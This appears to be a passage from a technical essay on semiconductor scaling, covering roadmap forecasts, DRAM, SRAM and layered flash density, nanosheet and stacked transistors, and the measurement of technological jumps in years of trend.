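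| Chip area | More than 50 percent smaller | More than 30 percent smaller | 28 percent smaller |
| Cost per chip | 35 to 40 percent lower | 15 percent lower | – |

The cost goal is hard to meet. If the area falls by 30 percent and the wafer costs 30 percent more, the chip costs 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 times as much as before, a saving of 9 percent. To save 15 percent, the chipmaker has to keep the wafer cost from rising more than about 21 percent.

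The outlook for energy worsened most. In 2016, IRDS forecast that the energy of a switching event would fall by about 36 percent per generation, but the later forecast was only 11 percent. Over five generations, the first rate reduces the energy about ninefold and the second only 1.8-fold. Clock speeds were expected to rise from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025 and then fall to 2.9 GHz by 2034.

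The outlook for density was better. A 28 percent smaller area in each generation raises density 1.39-fold. The 2020 table has five steps between 2020 and 2034, so density would rise 5.2-fold in 14 years, doubling about every six years. Doubling every two years would have given a 128-fold rise. In the terms used earlier, this projection is a slope change rather than a plateau or a continuation of the old trend.

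Imec's 2026 roadmap implies a similar pace. Logic designers build circuits from standard cells, whose width depends on the gate pitch. For the generation due in 2033, imec expects a gate pitch of 42 nm and a cell height of about 80 nm. For 2038, according to the market research firm TrendForce, it expects 39 nm and 50 nm. The product of gate pitch and cell height falls by a factor of 1.72 in five years, which would double density in a little over six years. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells, which stacked transistors help make possible, while the smaller gate pitch alone would raise density by only 8 percent.

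These gains also have limits. *The Scope and Challenges of Scaling in Advanced Technologies*, by Cheng, Lin and colleagues, calls one of them the "pin density wall". Smaller cells leave less room for the points where wires connect to them.

Lithography may be approaching a limit too. Hutcheson (2026), in *Are there no more wavelengths?*, reports that people at that year's main lithography conference were asking whether EUV was the last wavelength, and argues that Moore's law would effectively end if it was. Researchers are studying light of 6 to 7 nm, but it would need new sources, mirrors and resists. The current roadmap does not depend on this shorter wavelength, because a high-NA machine that can print 8 nm lines in one exposure could in principle print 4 nm lines with double patterning, well below the 7 nm at which the roadmap's half-pitch ends. Contacts, wire resistance and cost are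 likely to stop the shrinking before the wavelength does.

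## Memory: DRAM slowed, SRAM stalled and flash went vertical

Memory chips have followed different paths from logic chips. DRAM, computers' main memory, used to quadruple in capacity every three years, but its density now takes about ten years to double. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, stayed nearly the same size across TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm processes. Around 2013, makers of flash, which keeps data in phones and solid-state drives when the power is off, stopped trying to print ever smaller cells and began to stack them in layers.

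### The DRAM capacitor

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, with a single transistor as its switch. To read the bit, the transistor connects the capacitor to a long wire, the bitline, which many cells share. The charge spreads along the wire and slightly changes its voltage, and an amplifier at the end detects the change. If the wire starts at half the supply voltage V, the voltage changes by

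ΔV = (V/2) × C_s/(C_s + C_b).

Here C_s is the cell's capacitance and C_b is the bitline's. With a 1.1-volt supply, a 10-femtofarad cell and a 40-femtofarad bitline, the signal is 110 millivolts. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces the signal to 61 millivolts. Amplifiers differ slightly by chance, so a signal that is too small causes errors. The charge also leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. TSMC's *Memory* attributes DRAM being about ten times slower than SRAM to this refreshing.

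A DRAM cell therefore needs roughly the same capacitance however small it gets. Under Dennard's rule, a logic transistor's capacitance instead falls as the transistor shrinks, which helps it switch faster.

Manufacturers maintain the capacitance by making the capacitors taller. Suppose the capacitor is a round pillar 30 nm wide, with an insulator around its sides equivalent to 0.5 nm of silicon dioxide. To reach 10 femtofarads, the pillar has to be about 1,540 nm tall, or 51 times its width. If the next generation halves the pillar's footprint, its width falls to 21 nm and its circumference shrinks in proportion, so it has to be about 2,170 nm tall, or 102 times its width. Each halving of the footprint doubles this ratio, and tall, thin pillars are difficult to etch and can lean against their neighbours. A thinner insulator would allow shorter pillars, but electrons would tunnel through it,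 as they did through the gate oxide.

### How much DRAM slowed down

The growth rates up to 2010 come from a 2011 textbook by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, as quoted in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* by Rieber and Muehlhauser. The last row of the table comes from *the pace of progress 4 years later*.

| Period | Growth | Measure | Annual rate |
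|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 years up to 1998 | 4 times every three years | Capacity per chip | 59 percent |
| From 1998 | 2 times every two years | Capacity per chip | 41 percent |
| 2006–2010 | 2 times in four years | Capacity per chip | 19 percent |
| Recent years, as of late 2025 | About 2 times per decade | "Scaling", not defined further | 7 percent |

Over twelve years, the first rate multiplies capacity by 256 and the last by 2.3. The comparison is inexact because manufacturers can also raise a chip's capacity by making it larger, and because the last rate is based on what the post calls "quick measurements". Price data also show a slowdown. In Rieber's chart, DRAM capacity per dollar grows almost exactly exponentially for many years and then flattens.

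The LessWrong author thinks DRAM progress slowed suddenly and sharply, and has kept to the slower pace fairly steadily since. The textbook figures suggest a more gradual slowdown, with the doubling time lengthening from 18 months to two years and then to four. Either way, the slope changed, though less than it did for clock speeds, which nearly stopped rising. The post's author had expected DRAM to make even less progress after 2021 than it made.

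DRAM cells may not shrink even if half-pitch keeps falling until 2030, as the ITRS projected, because each cell also has to fit a capacitor.

### The six transistors of an SRAM cell

An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, built from four of its six transistors. Each inverter feeds its output into the other. If one output is high, it forces the other low, which keeps the first one high. The loop holds its state as long as it has power, so SRAM needs no capacitor and no refreshing. The remaining two transistors, called pass-gates, connect the loop to a pair of bitlines for reading and writing.

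The strengths of the six transistors have to be balanced. During a read, current flows from a bitline through a pass-gate into the side of the loop that holds a zero. A "pull-down" transistor has to drain this current quickly enough, or the voltage rises and the cell may flip. That favours a weak pass-gate, but during a write the pass-gate has to overpower the loop, which favours a strong one. Intel's engineers describe the same conflict in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025), and choose the ratio of strengths that lets the cell work at the lowest voltage.

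This balance leaves designers little room to save area. They can use fewer fins in each logic gate, but the smallest SRAM cells have none to spare. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* gives the ratio of transistor sizes in Intel's densest cell as 1:1:1, the minimum if each transistor has a single fin. That cell shrank from 0.0312 to 0.0240 square micrometres, which is 0.77 times its previous area, whereas earlier generations shrank cells to about 0.6 times.

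### Three generations at 0.021 square micrometres

TSMC's SRAM cells almost stopped shrinking. The company described its 3 nm processes at the IEDM conference in 2022, and WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) compared their SRAM cells with those of the 5 nm process. The 2 nm figure in the table comes from TSMC, and the A14 figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026).

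| TSMC process | Transistor | SRAM cell area | Compared with 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | FinFET | 0.021 µm² | – |
| 3 nm, first version (N3B) | FinFET | 0.0199 µm² | 5 percent smaller |
| 3 nm, second version (N3E) | FinFET | 0.021 µm² | Same |
| 2 nm | Nanosheet | 0.021 µm² | Same |
| A14, planned for 2028 | Nanosheet, second generation | Below 0.017 µm² | More than 19 percent smaller |

Logic kept shrinking in the meantime, so SRAM took up a growing share of each chip. WikiChip Fuse estimated the size of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. On TSMC's 16 nm process, the chip would measure about 255 square millimetres, with SRAM occupying 17.6 percent. At 5 nm, it would measure 56 square millimetres and SRAM's share would rise to 22.5 percent, so SRAM was already shrinking more slowly than logic before its cells stopped shrinking. At 3 nm, the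 chip would measure 44 square millimetres, with SRAM occupying nearly 30 percent. Between 5 nm and 3 nm, the logic would shrink by 28 percent, but the whole chip by only 21 percent.

TSMC did increase SRAM density at 2 nm, by a factor of 1.1, without shrinking the cell. An SRAM block also contains amplifiers and other circuits at the ends of its bitlines, and longer bitlines let more cells share them. Leakage limits the length, because the current from the cell being read has to be distinguishable from the combined leakage of all the others. If a cell delivers 10,000 times as much current when on as when off, the other cells' combined leakage is 2.6 percent of the current from the cell being read on a 256-cell bitline and 5.1 percent on a 512-cell bitline. Nanosheet transistors have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current, and LaPedus reports that this allowed TSMC to go from 256 to 512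 cells per bitline.

This source of density is nearly exhausted. TSMC's 2 nm SRAM holds 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. If a megabit means 2^20 bits, the memory cells already fill 84 percent of the area, so removing all the other circuitry would raise density by only another 19 percent.

Intel's 18A process, which also uses nanosheets, has the same cell size of 0.021 square micrometres, 0.88 times the area of its predecessor's cell. The process supplies power from the back of the chip, which saves space in logic, but Intel found that putting the power connections inside the memory cell would make the cell considerably larger.

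TSMC's A14 process should end the company's standstill in SRAM. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* that TSMC plans trial production in 2027. The A14 cell would be 19 percent smaller than the 2 nm cell, fitting 1.24 times as many bits into the same area. The 19 percent figure comes from Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028*, not from TSMC, and is based on a reported target of less than 0.017 square micrometres. In *An Innovation Pioneer*, TSMC promises a gain of more than 20 percent in logic density for A14, so SRAM would roughly keep up with logic for one generation, partly because logic now improves slowly too.

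WikiChip Fuse asked in 2022 whether SRAM was dead, although it expected some further shrinking. The A14 cell is smaller, as expected, but progress is still much slower than it once was. A 1.24-fold gain in density from TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020 to A14 in 2028 corresponds to a doubling in about 26 years, whereas Intel's cell halved in area in the two years between its 45 and 32 nm generations.

The ITRS roadmaps implied much smaller SRAM cells than TSMC's 2 nm process has. The 2013 area model puts a cell at 60 times the square of the half-pitch. This rule had worked reasonably well for Intel's 45 nm process, where a half-pitch of 80 nm gives 0.38 square micrometres and the actual cell was 0.346. The 2015 edition forecast a half-pitch of 10 nm in 2021, which would make the cell 60 × 10² = 6,000 square nanometres, or 0.006 square micrometres. TSMC's cell is 3.5 times as large, partly because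 the half-pitch shrank more slowly than forecast.

Chipmakers have begun to place memory above the processor instead. In 2022 AMD bonded a separate piece of SRAM to the top of a processor, which adds capacity without a denser cell. TSMC has built an experimental DRAM that could sit on top of logic circuits. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, puts the density of this DRAM at 63.7 megabits per square millimetre, less than twice that of modern SRAM. Micron's newest ordinary DRAM is about nine times as dense as TSMC's experimental DRAM and roughly 15 times as dense as TSMC's 2 nm SRAM, but it is too slow to replace memory on the processor.

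### Flash in layers

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer between its gate and its channel that can trap electrons. Trapped electrons raise the threshold voltage, so the chip reads the cell by checking whether it conducts at a given gate voltage. The electrons stay trapped without power. Most flash stores several bits in each cell by distinguishing several levels of charge, such as eight levels for three bits.

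Small flat cells hold too few electrons to store several bits reliably. If the capacitance between the gate and the trapping layer is 5 attofarads, about 31 electrons shift the threshold by one volt. Eight levels spread over five volts are 0.7 volts apart, or only 22 electrons. Losing a few electrons blurs the boundary between two levels. Charge in neighbouring cells disturbs the reading further, and those cells move closer with each shrink.

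Manufacturers got around this limit by arranging the rows of cells vertically. They deposit a stack of alternating conducting and insulating films, etch deep holes through it, and coat the inside of each hole with a charge-trapping layer and a thin silicon channel. A cell forms wherever a hole passes through a conducting film, which acts as the cell's gate. Samsung began mass-producing chips of this kind in 2013, with 24 layers.

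The number of bits per unit area is now the number of layers times the bits per cell, divided by the footprint of one hole. Adding layers can therefore raise density even as the printed dimensions grow. Suppose a flat cell measures 32 by 32 nm and the layered cell that replaces it measures 128 by 128 nm. The new footprint is 16 times as large, so the chip needs 16 layers to match the flat chip's density. With 24 layers it is 1.5 times as dense, and with 96 layers it is six times as dense. The larger cells can also hold more electrons.

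In this example, the first layered generation increases density by less than the usual doubling, so the new structure causes no sudden jump in density. It mainly helps later generations, which can add layers when the flat cell could hardly have shrunk further.

Adding layers also affects cost differently from shrinking cells. One round of printing and etching makes holes for all the layers at once, so the most expensive steps do not multiply with the number of cells, but each film still adds some cost. If every layer adds 1 percent to the cost of an otherwise finished wafer, going from 24 to 48 layers cuts the cost per bit by 40 percent, but going from 96 to 192 cuts it by only 26 percent. The price per bit can therefore fall more slowly even while density doubles on schedule. Hole depth is another limit. If each layer and its insulation are 50 nm thick, 200 layers form a stack 10 micrometres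 high, and a hole 100 nm wide through it has to be 100 times as deep as it is wide.

### Plans for 3D DRAM

DRAM makers hope to follow flash by building many layers of memory cells together on one wafer. According to the LessWrong post, plans to move to this 3D DRAM have become increasingly firm, and it should improve much faster than current DRAM. The post distinguishes 3D DRAM from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks separately made DRAM chips. HBM fits more memory into the same floor area, but the factory still has to make every chip in the stack, so HBM offers no comparable saving per bit.

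The capacitor makes stacking harder in DRAM than in flash. One approach lays the capacitor on its side, so that its length no longer adds to the height of each layer. The pillar in the earlier example would then extend about 1,540 nm across the chip. If an upright cell occupies 50 by 50 nm and a sideways one 50 by 1,540 nm, the chip needs about 31 layers to match the old density. Designers would have to shorten the capacitor or stack dozens of layers before 3D DRAM became any denser.

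### Price shocks

Prices can also break a trend when the technology has not changed. The cost per gigabyte of magnetic hard drives had fallen exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. According to Rieber, prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Some companies had set their own prices assuming that storage would keep getting cheaper, and they struggled to deliver.

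Rieber attributes the slowdown to the disaster and contrasts it with the stall in clock speeds, which was caused by physical limits. The disaster explains the sudden rise in prices well but the flat years afterwards less well, because factories can be rebuilt and prices should move back towards their old trend once supply recovers. The lasting change in slope suggests that something else also slowed the decline, such as weaker competition or slower technical progress.

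The memory shortage of 2026 began when AI data centres bought up much of the available supply. The shortage raised the price per bit but did not reduce the number of bits per square millimetre, so a forecaster who had only price data could mistake it for a physical limit. SRAM price data could mislead in the same way, because prices fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly from 1990, long before SRAM cells stopped shrinking.

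A price shock makes a forecast wrong for longer when the underlying trend is slow. If a shortage doubles the price of DRAM and never eases, technical progress would offset the increase in 18 months at the pre-1998 rate, but would take ten years at a rate of one doubling per decade.

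## Nanosheets, backside power and stacked transistors

Logic chips are going through their largest change in structure since the FinFET. In 2022 Samsung began making nanosheet transistors, whose channel is a stack of thin sheets with the gate on all four sides of each sheet. TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. Intel has also moved the power supply to the back of the chip, and several laboratories are trying to stack one of the two types of transistor on the other. TSMC's switch to nanosheets improved speed and power about as much as an ordinary generation does, but improved density less.

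### Why sheets replaced fins

Fins could not get much thinner. Lammers's Semiconductor Digest report on the 2024 IEDM conference gives an explanation from Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys. Printing and etching determine a fin's width, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nm. Fins thinner than about 3.5 nm may collapse, so to allow for this variation, manufacturers can't safely aim for less than about 5.5 nm.

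To make nanosheets, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium and fills the gaps with the gate. Crystal growth sets each sheet's thickness, which varies by less than 0.2 nm. This precision keeps threshold voltages uniform, because the threshold rises as silicon gets very thin. In the simplest quantum model, the increase is proportional to the inverse square of the thickness, so it is 2.5 times as large at 3.5 nm as at 5.5 nm.

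A gate on all four sides controls the channel better than one on three, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Designers can also make the sheets wide for fast circuits or narrow to save power, whereas with fins they can only choose how many to use. Three sheets that are 5 nm thick and 15 nm wide have a combined perimeter of 3 × 2 × (15 + 5) = 120 nm, which is the effective width of the channel. If the sheets are 40 nm wide, it is 270 nm.

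As with fins, the benefit is largest at low voltage. TSMC's Geoff Yeap told the conference that the company's 2 nm process, N2, gains an additional 20 percent in speed at low voltage and is substantially more efficient below 0.6 volts.

### Power from the back

On an ordinary chip, power and signals share the wiring above the transistors. The supply current may have to cross 15 or more layers of metal, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, and it loses voltage on the way.

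A processor that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes. If its supply path has a resistance of 50 microohms, the voltage drops by 50 millivolts along the way and the transistors receive 0.65 volts. If the resistance is 20 microohms instead, a 0.67-volt supply gives the transistors the same 0.65 volts, and the chip uses about 4 percent less power.

To supply power from the back, the factory bonds the finished front of the wafer to a second wafer, thins the silicon from behind and adds power lines there. This frees space at the front for more signal wires or smaller cells. Intel's version connects to the transistors' contacts, while TSMC's connects directly to the source and drain, which is harder to make but saves more area.

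Intel tested backside power separately from nanosheets. In 2023 it reported that backside power had raised the measured speed of a FinFET test chip by about 6 percent. That is less than half the speed gain TSMC announces for a full generation.

### What the manufacturers announced

The figures in the next table are manufacturers' announcements, not independent measurements. A designer can take the full speed gain, the full power saving, or part of each. The N2 figures come from Lammers, and the comparison of A14 with N2 comes from 凤凰网. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) compares A14 with N2P, an improved version of N2. The remaining gains come from announcements by Samsung in 2022, by TSMC in 2024, and by Intel about its own processes.

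| Process | Volume production | Main change | Compared with | Speed | Power | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 3 nm | 2022 | Nanosheets | Samsung 5 nm | 23% higher | 45% lower | 1.19 times |
| TSMC N2 | Late 2025 | Nanosheets | TSMC 3 nm | 15% higher | 30% lower | 1.15 times |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | Nanosheets and backside power | Intel 3 | 15% higher per watt | – | 1.3 times |
| TSMC A16 | 2026, as planned in 2024 | Backside power | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | Up to 1.1 times |
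| TSMC A14 | Planned for late 2028 | Second-generation nanosheets | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.2 times |
| TSMC A14 | Planned for late 2028 | Second-generation nanosheets | N2P | Up to 14% higher | 23% lower | – |
| Intel 14A | Planned for about 2028–2029 | Second generation of both | 18A | 15–20% higher per watt | – | 1.3 times |

TSMC gave the comparison with N2P in November 2026, when it told customers that they could start designing A14 chips. Together, the two A14 rows imply that N2P uses between 3 and 9 percent less power than N2. 快科技's *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026) reports that A13, a refined version of A14 that is about 6 percent smaller, should follow in late 2029. A14 seems to be on schedule. In July, Shilov's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026) reported that A14 was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage.

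### Gains with and without a new structure

TSMC's processes offer the best comparison because only one of three successive generations changed the transistor's structure. The 3 nm process kept the FinFET, N2 introduced nanosheets, and A14 will refine them.

| Generation | Structure | Speed | Power | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm | FinFET, as before | 15% higher | 30% lower | About 1.27 times |
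| 3 nm to N2 | New | 15% higher | 30% lower | 1.15 times |
| N2 to A14 | Nanosheets, as before | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.2 times |

The speed and power figures for 3 nm are the upper limits TSMC announced. The density figure comes from WikiChip Fuse's hypothetical chip, so it is less comparable than the others.

Speed and power show no jump at N2, where TSMC introduced nanosheet transistors, and density rose least in that generation. This is partly because the gate pitch was already 45 nm in TSMC's 3 nm process, and imec lists about 48 nm for the 2 nm generation. Density also rose little when TSMC introduced fins but kept the wiring from its 20 nm process.

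N2 roughly meets the IRDS's 2020 goals for speed and energy, but its higher density shrinks a chip by only 13 percent, short of the goal of more than 30 percent. At A14's pace of 1.2 times in three years, density would take about 11 years to double, compared with the roughly six years implied by the 2020 IRDS forecast.

Samsung's figures look more like a jump, because a 45 percent power saving is close to what Intel announced for its first FinFETs. But the 45 percent was an upper limit, and it covers more than one step, since Samsung compared the new process with its 5 nm process and not with the 4 nm one in between.

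Intel's density gains are larger than TSMC's, possibly because Intel started from larger cells. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038, CFET transistors become viable* lists a gate pitch of 50 nm for 18A and a cell height of 160 nm for its dense version. Multiplying the two gives an area 26 percent larger than imec's figure for the 2 nm generation.

Few nanosheet processors were on sale by 2025, so measurements of finished processors cover only the beginning of this transition. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, presents transistor counts per processor from 1975 to 2025 and concludes that Moore's law is slowing, but the data mostly describe the FinFET years. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that the industry's improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed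 to a crawl" despite massive research.

Nanosheets may still have mattered a great deal. If fins could not become thinner, another generation of FinFETs might have delivered much less than 15 percent more speed. TSMC's announcements don't include a hypothetical 2 nm FinFET for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much less.

### How transistors can be stacked

The n-type and p-type transistors of a logic gate normally sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary FET, or CFET, stacks one above the other, which removes the gap and lets both use the same area of the chip. Intel's experiments suggest that this could make logic circuits 30 to 50 percent smaller, which would multiply density by 1.4 to 2.

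Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes two main ways to build stacked transistors. In the monolithic method, the factory shapes both transistors in one series of steps, which requires etching and filling a very tall, narrow structure. In the sequential method, it makes the two transistors separately. Each step is simpler, but the factory has to flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes alignment harder. Imec considers the monolithic method the faster route to production.

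Connecting to the lower transistor is difficult in either case. In 2026 imec improved its method of doing this from the back of the wafer. This cut the connection's resistance to about a fifth, and the current through the lower transistor rose fivefold. The share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45 to 85 percent, which is still far too low for a product. If failures are independent, only about one in eleven million circuits with 100 such transistors would work.

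TSMC has built larger circuits. It reported a working inverter in 2024, and EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) listed its 101-stage chain, a standard test circuit. 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) describes a TSMC test circuit of about 1,000 transistors. IBM showed a stacked transistor in June 2026 and said production could begin within five years at the earliest. No manufacturer has announced a production schedule.

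### Imec's roadmap for density

Imec develops new processes with most of the large chipmakers, and its May 2026 roadmap lists CFETs as a candidate for the A7 generation in 2033. The table uses the product of gate pitch and cell height to estimate how much CFETs would increase density. A track is the space for one metal wire.

| Generation | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Tracks | Density gain |
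|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6 | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5.5 | 1.22 times |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 5.5 | 1.26 times |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 4.5 | 1.23 times |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 4 | 1.25 times |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3 | 1.38 times |

The density gain at A7 is about the same as at A14 and slightly smaller than at A10, both of which would use nanosheets, so density does not jump at A7. At A10, the whole gain comes from finer wires and a smaller gate pitch, because the number of tracks stays at 5.5. At A7, the gate pitch and wire spacing stay the same, and the gain comes entirely from removing one track.

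Logic density doubles with CFETs, but over three generations, with area falling by a factor of 2.1 between A10 and A3 in seven or eight years. Over the whole table, density grows 3.25-fold in about 12 years, doubling roughly every seven.

Speed would improve even less. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology*, simulated CFET circuits at A7 run about as fast as today's 2 nm nanosheet circuits, and only if designers reduce unwanted capacitance. Smaller cells have narrower sheets, which carry less current. A5 and A3 would need further changes just to maintain speed. One is to cut the silicon for each type of transistor along a different crystal direction, which increases current by up to 20 percent.

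Stacking whole circuits can produce a larger step. 快科技 reports that Huawei stacked parts of the logic in its Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor and raised transistor density by 53.5 percent, from an implied 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre. This is the clearest candidate for a level jump in density in the current transition. As with high-bandwidth memory, stacking probably reduces cost much less than it raises density.

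### Dates that keep moving

The last ITRS edition forecast transistors with gates on all sides of the channel from about 2019. Samsung introduced them three years later than that, and TSMC and Intel six years later. An older imec roadmap came closer for most of the industry, with nanosheets arriving in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*.

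Stacked transistors have moved much further. The comparison is approximate because the IRDS projections are for stacked layers of circuits, while imec's are for stacking the two transistors of a logic gate.

| Forecast | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IRDS, 2016 | After 2024 | At least 8 |
| IRDS, 2020 | 2031 | 11 |
| Imec, May 2026 | About 2033 | 7 |
| Imec, November 2026 | 2036 | 10 |

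In ten years of forecasts, stacked transistors (CFETs) have hardly come any closer. The latest delay came in 2026. In February, imec expected CFETs to arrive with the A7 (0.7 nm) generation. In September, it described them as one option for that generation, alongside improved nanosheets and chips divided into several stacked layers. In November, according to 快科技, its chief executive Patrick Vandenameele said commercial use would have to wait until the 0.5 nm generation in 2036.

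Such long waits are common for new structures. TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* notes that the wait for nanosheets was more than ten years after IBM first disclosed them in 2014, although Samsung took only eight. It dates the first CFET proposal to about 2006, so a wait until 2036 would be about 30 years. Imec says the industry is reluctant to change structures because of the cost of new tools and the added risk, and argues that a structure must last several generations to be worth adopting.

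After CFETs, imec plans to replace the silicon channel with two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick. Intel researchers made a 3 nm silicon sheet without slowing its electrons, but in thinner sheets, collisions with the surface slowed them. A naturally thin material such as tungsten disulfide could allow shorter gates.

Imec's 2026 roadmap places channels made of two-dimensional materials in the A2 generation, around 2041. Its earlier roadmap had A2 in 2036 (Bits&Chips, *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*), and Wccftech reports another version that extends to 2046. Laboratory work is further along than those dates might suggest. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that imec, ASML and TSMC made both n-type and p-type transistors from two-dimensional materials on a full-size wafer at a 50 nm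 pitch, and that 94 percent of them worked.

### The same changes in a different order

Manufacturers have introduced these changes at different times and in different combinations. Samsung introduced nanosheets without backside power, three years before its rivals. Intel combined the two in 18A, after cancelling an earlier process, 20A, that would also have combined them. TSMC separated them, with nanosheets in N2 and backside power in A16, but its A14 process will at first supply power from the front again. *Intel eyes dual-side power in 1.4nm push against TSMC* (Chen, 2026) reports that Intel is considering power from both sides for a later version of 14A.

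The three companies appear to have some freedom to choose whichever improvement is ready and worth its cost. TSMC reached its usual gains at 3 nm with fins, while Samsung was already using nanosheets. If physics forced each change at a particular size, all three companies would have made it at about the same point. Backside power is also optional for now, because many products gain too little from it to justify the extra steps.

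Adopting a structure early has not put a company permanently ahead, either. Industry observers quoted by Chen think Intel and Samsung are taking on harder technologies to catch up with TSMC. Intel's 14A is due to combine backside power with high-NA lithography, while the first version of TSMC's A14 will use neither. Yet Intel expects the two processes to perform almost equally (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*).

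## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

None of the new materials and transistor structures lifted density well above its trend in a single generation. A few brought an unusually large improvement in leakage, speed or energy use. Nearly all the lasting changes in trend were slowdowns, which began when a physical or economic limit took effect.

| Transition or limit | Roadmap date | Actual date | Level jump | Slope change |
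|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on clock speed | None (2005 edition) | By 2006 | None | Growth fell from about 40 percent a year to almost zero |
| Strained silicon | After 2007 (2001 edition) | 2003 | None | None |
| High-k insulator and metal gate | 2005 and 2007 (2001 edition) | 2007 | Large in gate leakage, small in speed | None in density |
| FinFET | 2011 (2005 edition), 2015 (2009 edition) | 2011 at Intel, about 2015 at TSMC and Samsung | Moderate in power, none in density | None clear |
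| End of gate shrinking | 2021 (2015 edition) | Not yet reached | None | Slower shrinking |
| EUV | 2018 (2015 edition) | 2018 | None in half-pitch | None clear |
| DRAM slowdown | – | From about 1998 | None | Doubling time rose from 18 months to about ten years |
| SRAM standstill | None (2015 edition) | From about 2020 | None | Cells almost stopped shrinking |
| Layered flash | – | 2013 | None | Growth continued after flat cells reached their limit |
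| Nanosheet | 2019 (2015 edition) | 2022 at Samsung, 2025 at TSMC and Intel | None at TSMC | Density was already slowing |

The roadmaps predicted the dates of most transitions to within a few years, but they were less accurate about limits. The 2005 tables contain no limit on clock speed, and the 2015 edition predicted that gates would stop shrinking about a decade earlier than later roadmaps do.

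### Gains in years of trend

A 50 percent gain is little more than one year's progress for a quantity that grows 40 percent a year, but more than eight years' progress for one that grows 5 percent. Converting gains into years of trend puts them on the same scale. If a quantity is R times as high as its trend predicted, and the trend is growth at a rate g per year, the excess is worth

years = ln(R)/ln(1 + g).

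ITRS's usual trend for transistor speed was an increase of 17 percent a year. Intel's first FinFETs were 37 percent faster at low voltage than the previous generation of transistors, a gain that would take 2.0 years at the trend rate (ln(1.37)/ln(1.17) = 2.0). The previous generation had entered production two years earlier, so the excess over the trend is zero.

The clock forecast was much further off. ITRS projected 28.4 GHz for 2014, but processors ran at about 4.0 GHz. At 17% growth per year, that 7.1-fold gap equals 12.5 years of progress (ln(7.1)/ln(1.17)). Both figures are for 2014, so there is no waiting time to subtract.

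| Quantity | Result against trend or forecast | Trend per year | Years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed in 2014 | 7.1 times lower | 17% | 12.5 behind |
| Transistor speed at equal leakage, high-k | 1.13 times higher | 5% | 2.3 ahead |
| Transistor speed at low voltage, FinFET | Equal | 17% | 0 |
| Power at equal speed, FinFET | 1.4 times better | 20% | 1.9 ahead |
| SRAM cell area in 2021 | 3.5 times larger | 41% | 3.6 behind |
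| Density at TSMC, 2020–2025 | 3.2 times lower | 32% | 4.1 behind |

The largest gain equals less than two and a half years of progress at the trend rate, while the clock forecast alone missed by more than twelve years. The trends for high-k speed and FinFET power are rough because each is based on one or two Intel generations. The FinFET's power saving would not put it ahead at all if the trend were ITRS's goal of halving power in every generation.

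Gate leakage needs separate treatment because it had been getting worse. It had risen about 100-fold in two years, or tenfold a year. At that rate, the 25-fold drop in Intel's n-type transistors undid 1.4 years of increase, and the 1,000-fold drop in its p-type transistors undid three years.

The choice of trend can considerably change how many years of progress an improvement represents, and as a trend slows, ordinary improvements start to look like jumps. Huawei's stacked phone processor packed 53.5 percent more transistors into each square millimetre. That is at most 1.5 years of progress if density normally doubles every 2.5 years, but about six years if it doubles only once a decade, as it has recently at TSMC.

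### AI Impacts' search for jumps

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, used almost the same measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly, to get a baseline for judging whether AI might. It called an advance a discontinuity if it brought at least ten years of progress at once, and a large one if it brought at least a hundred years.

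AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with a linear trend. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

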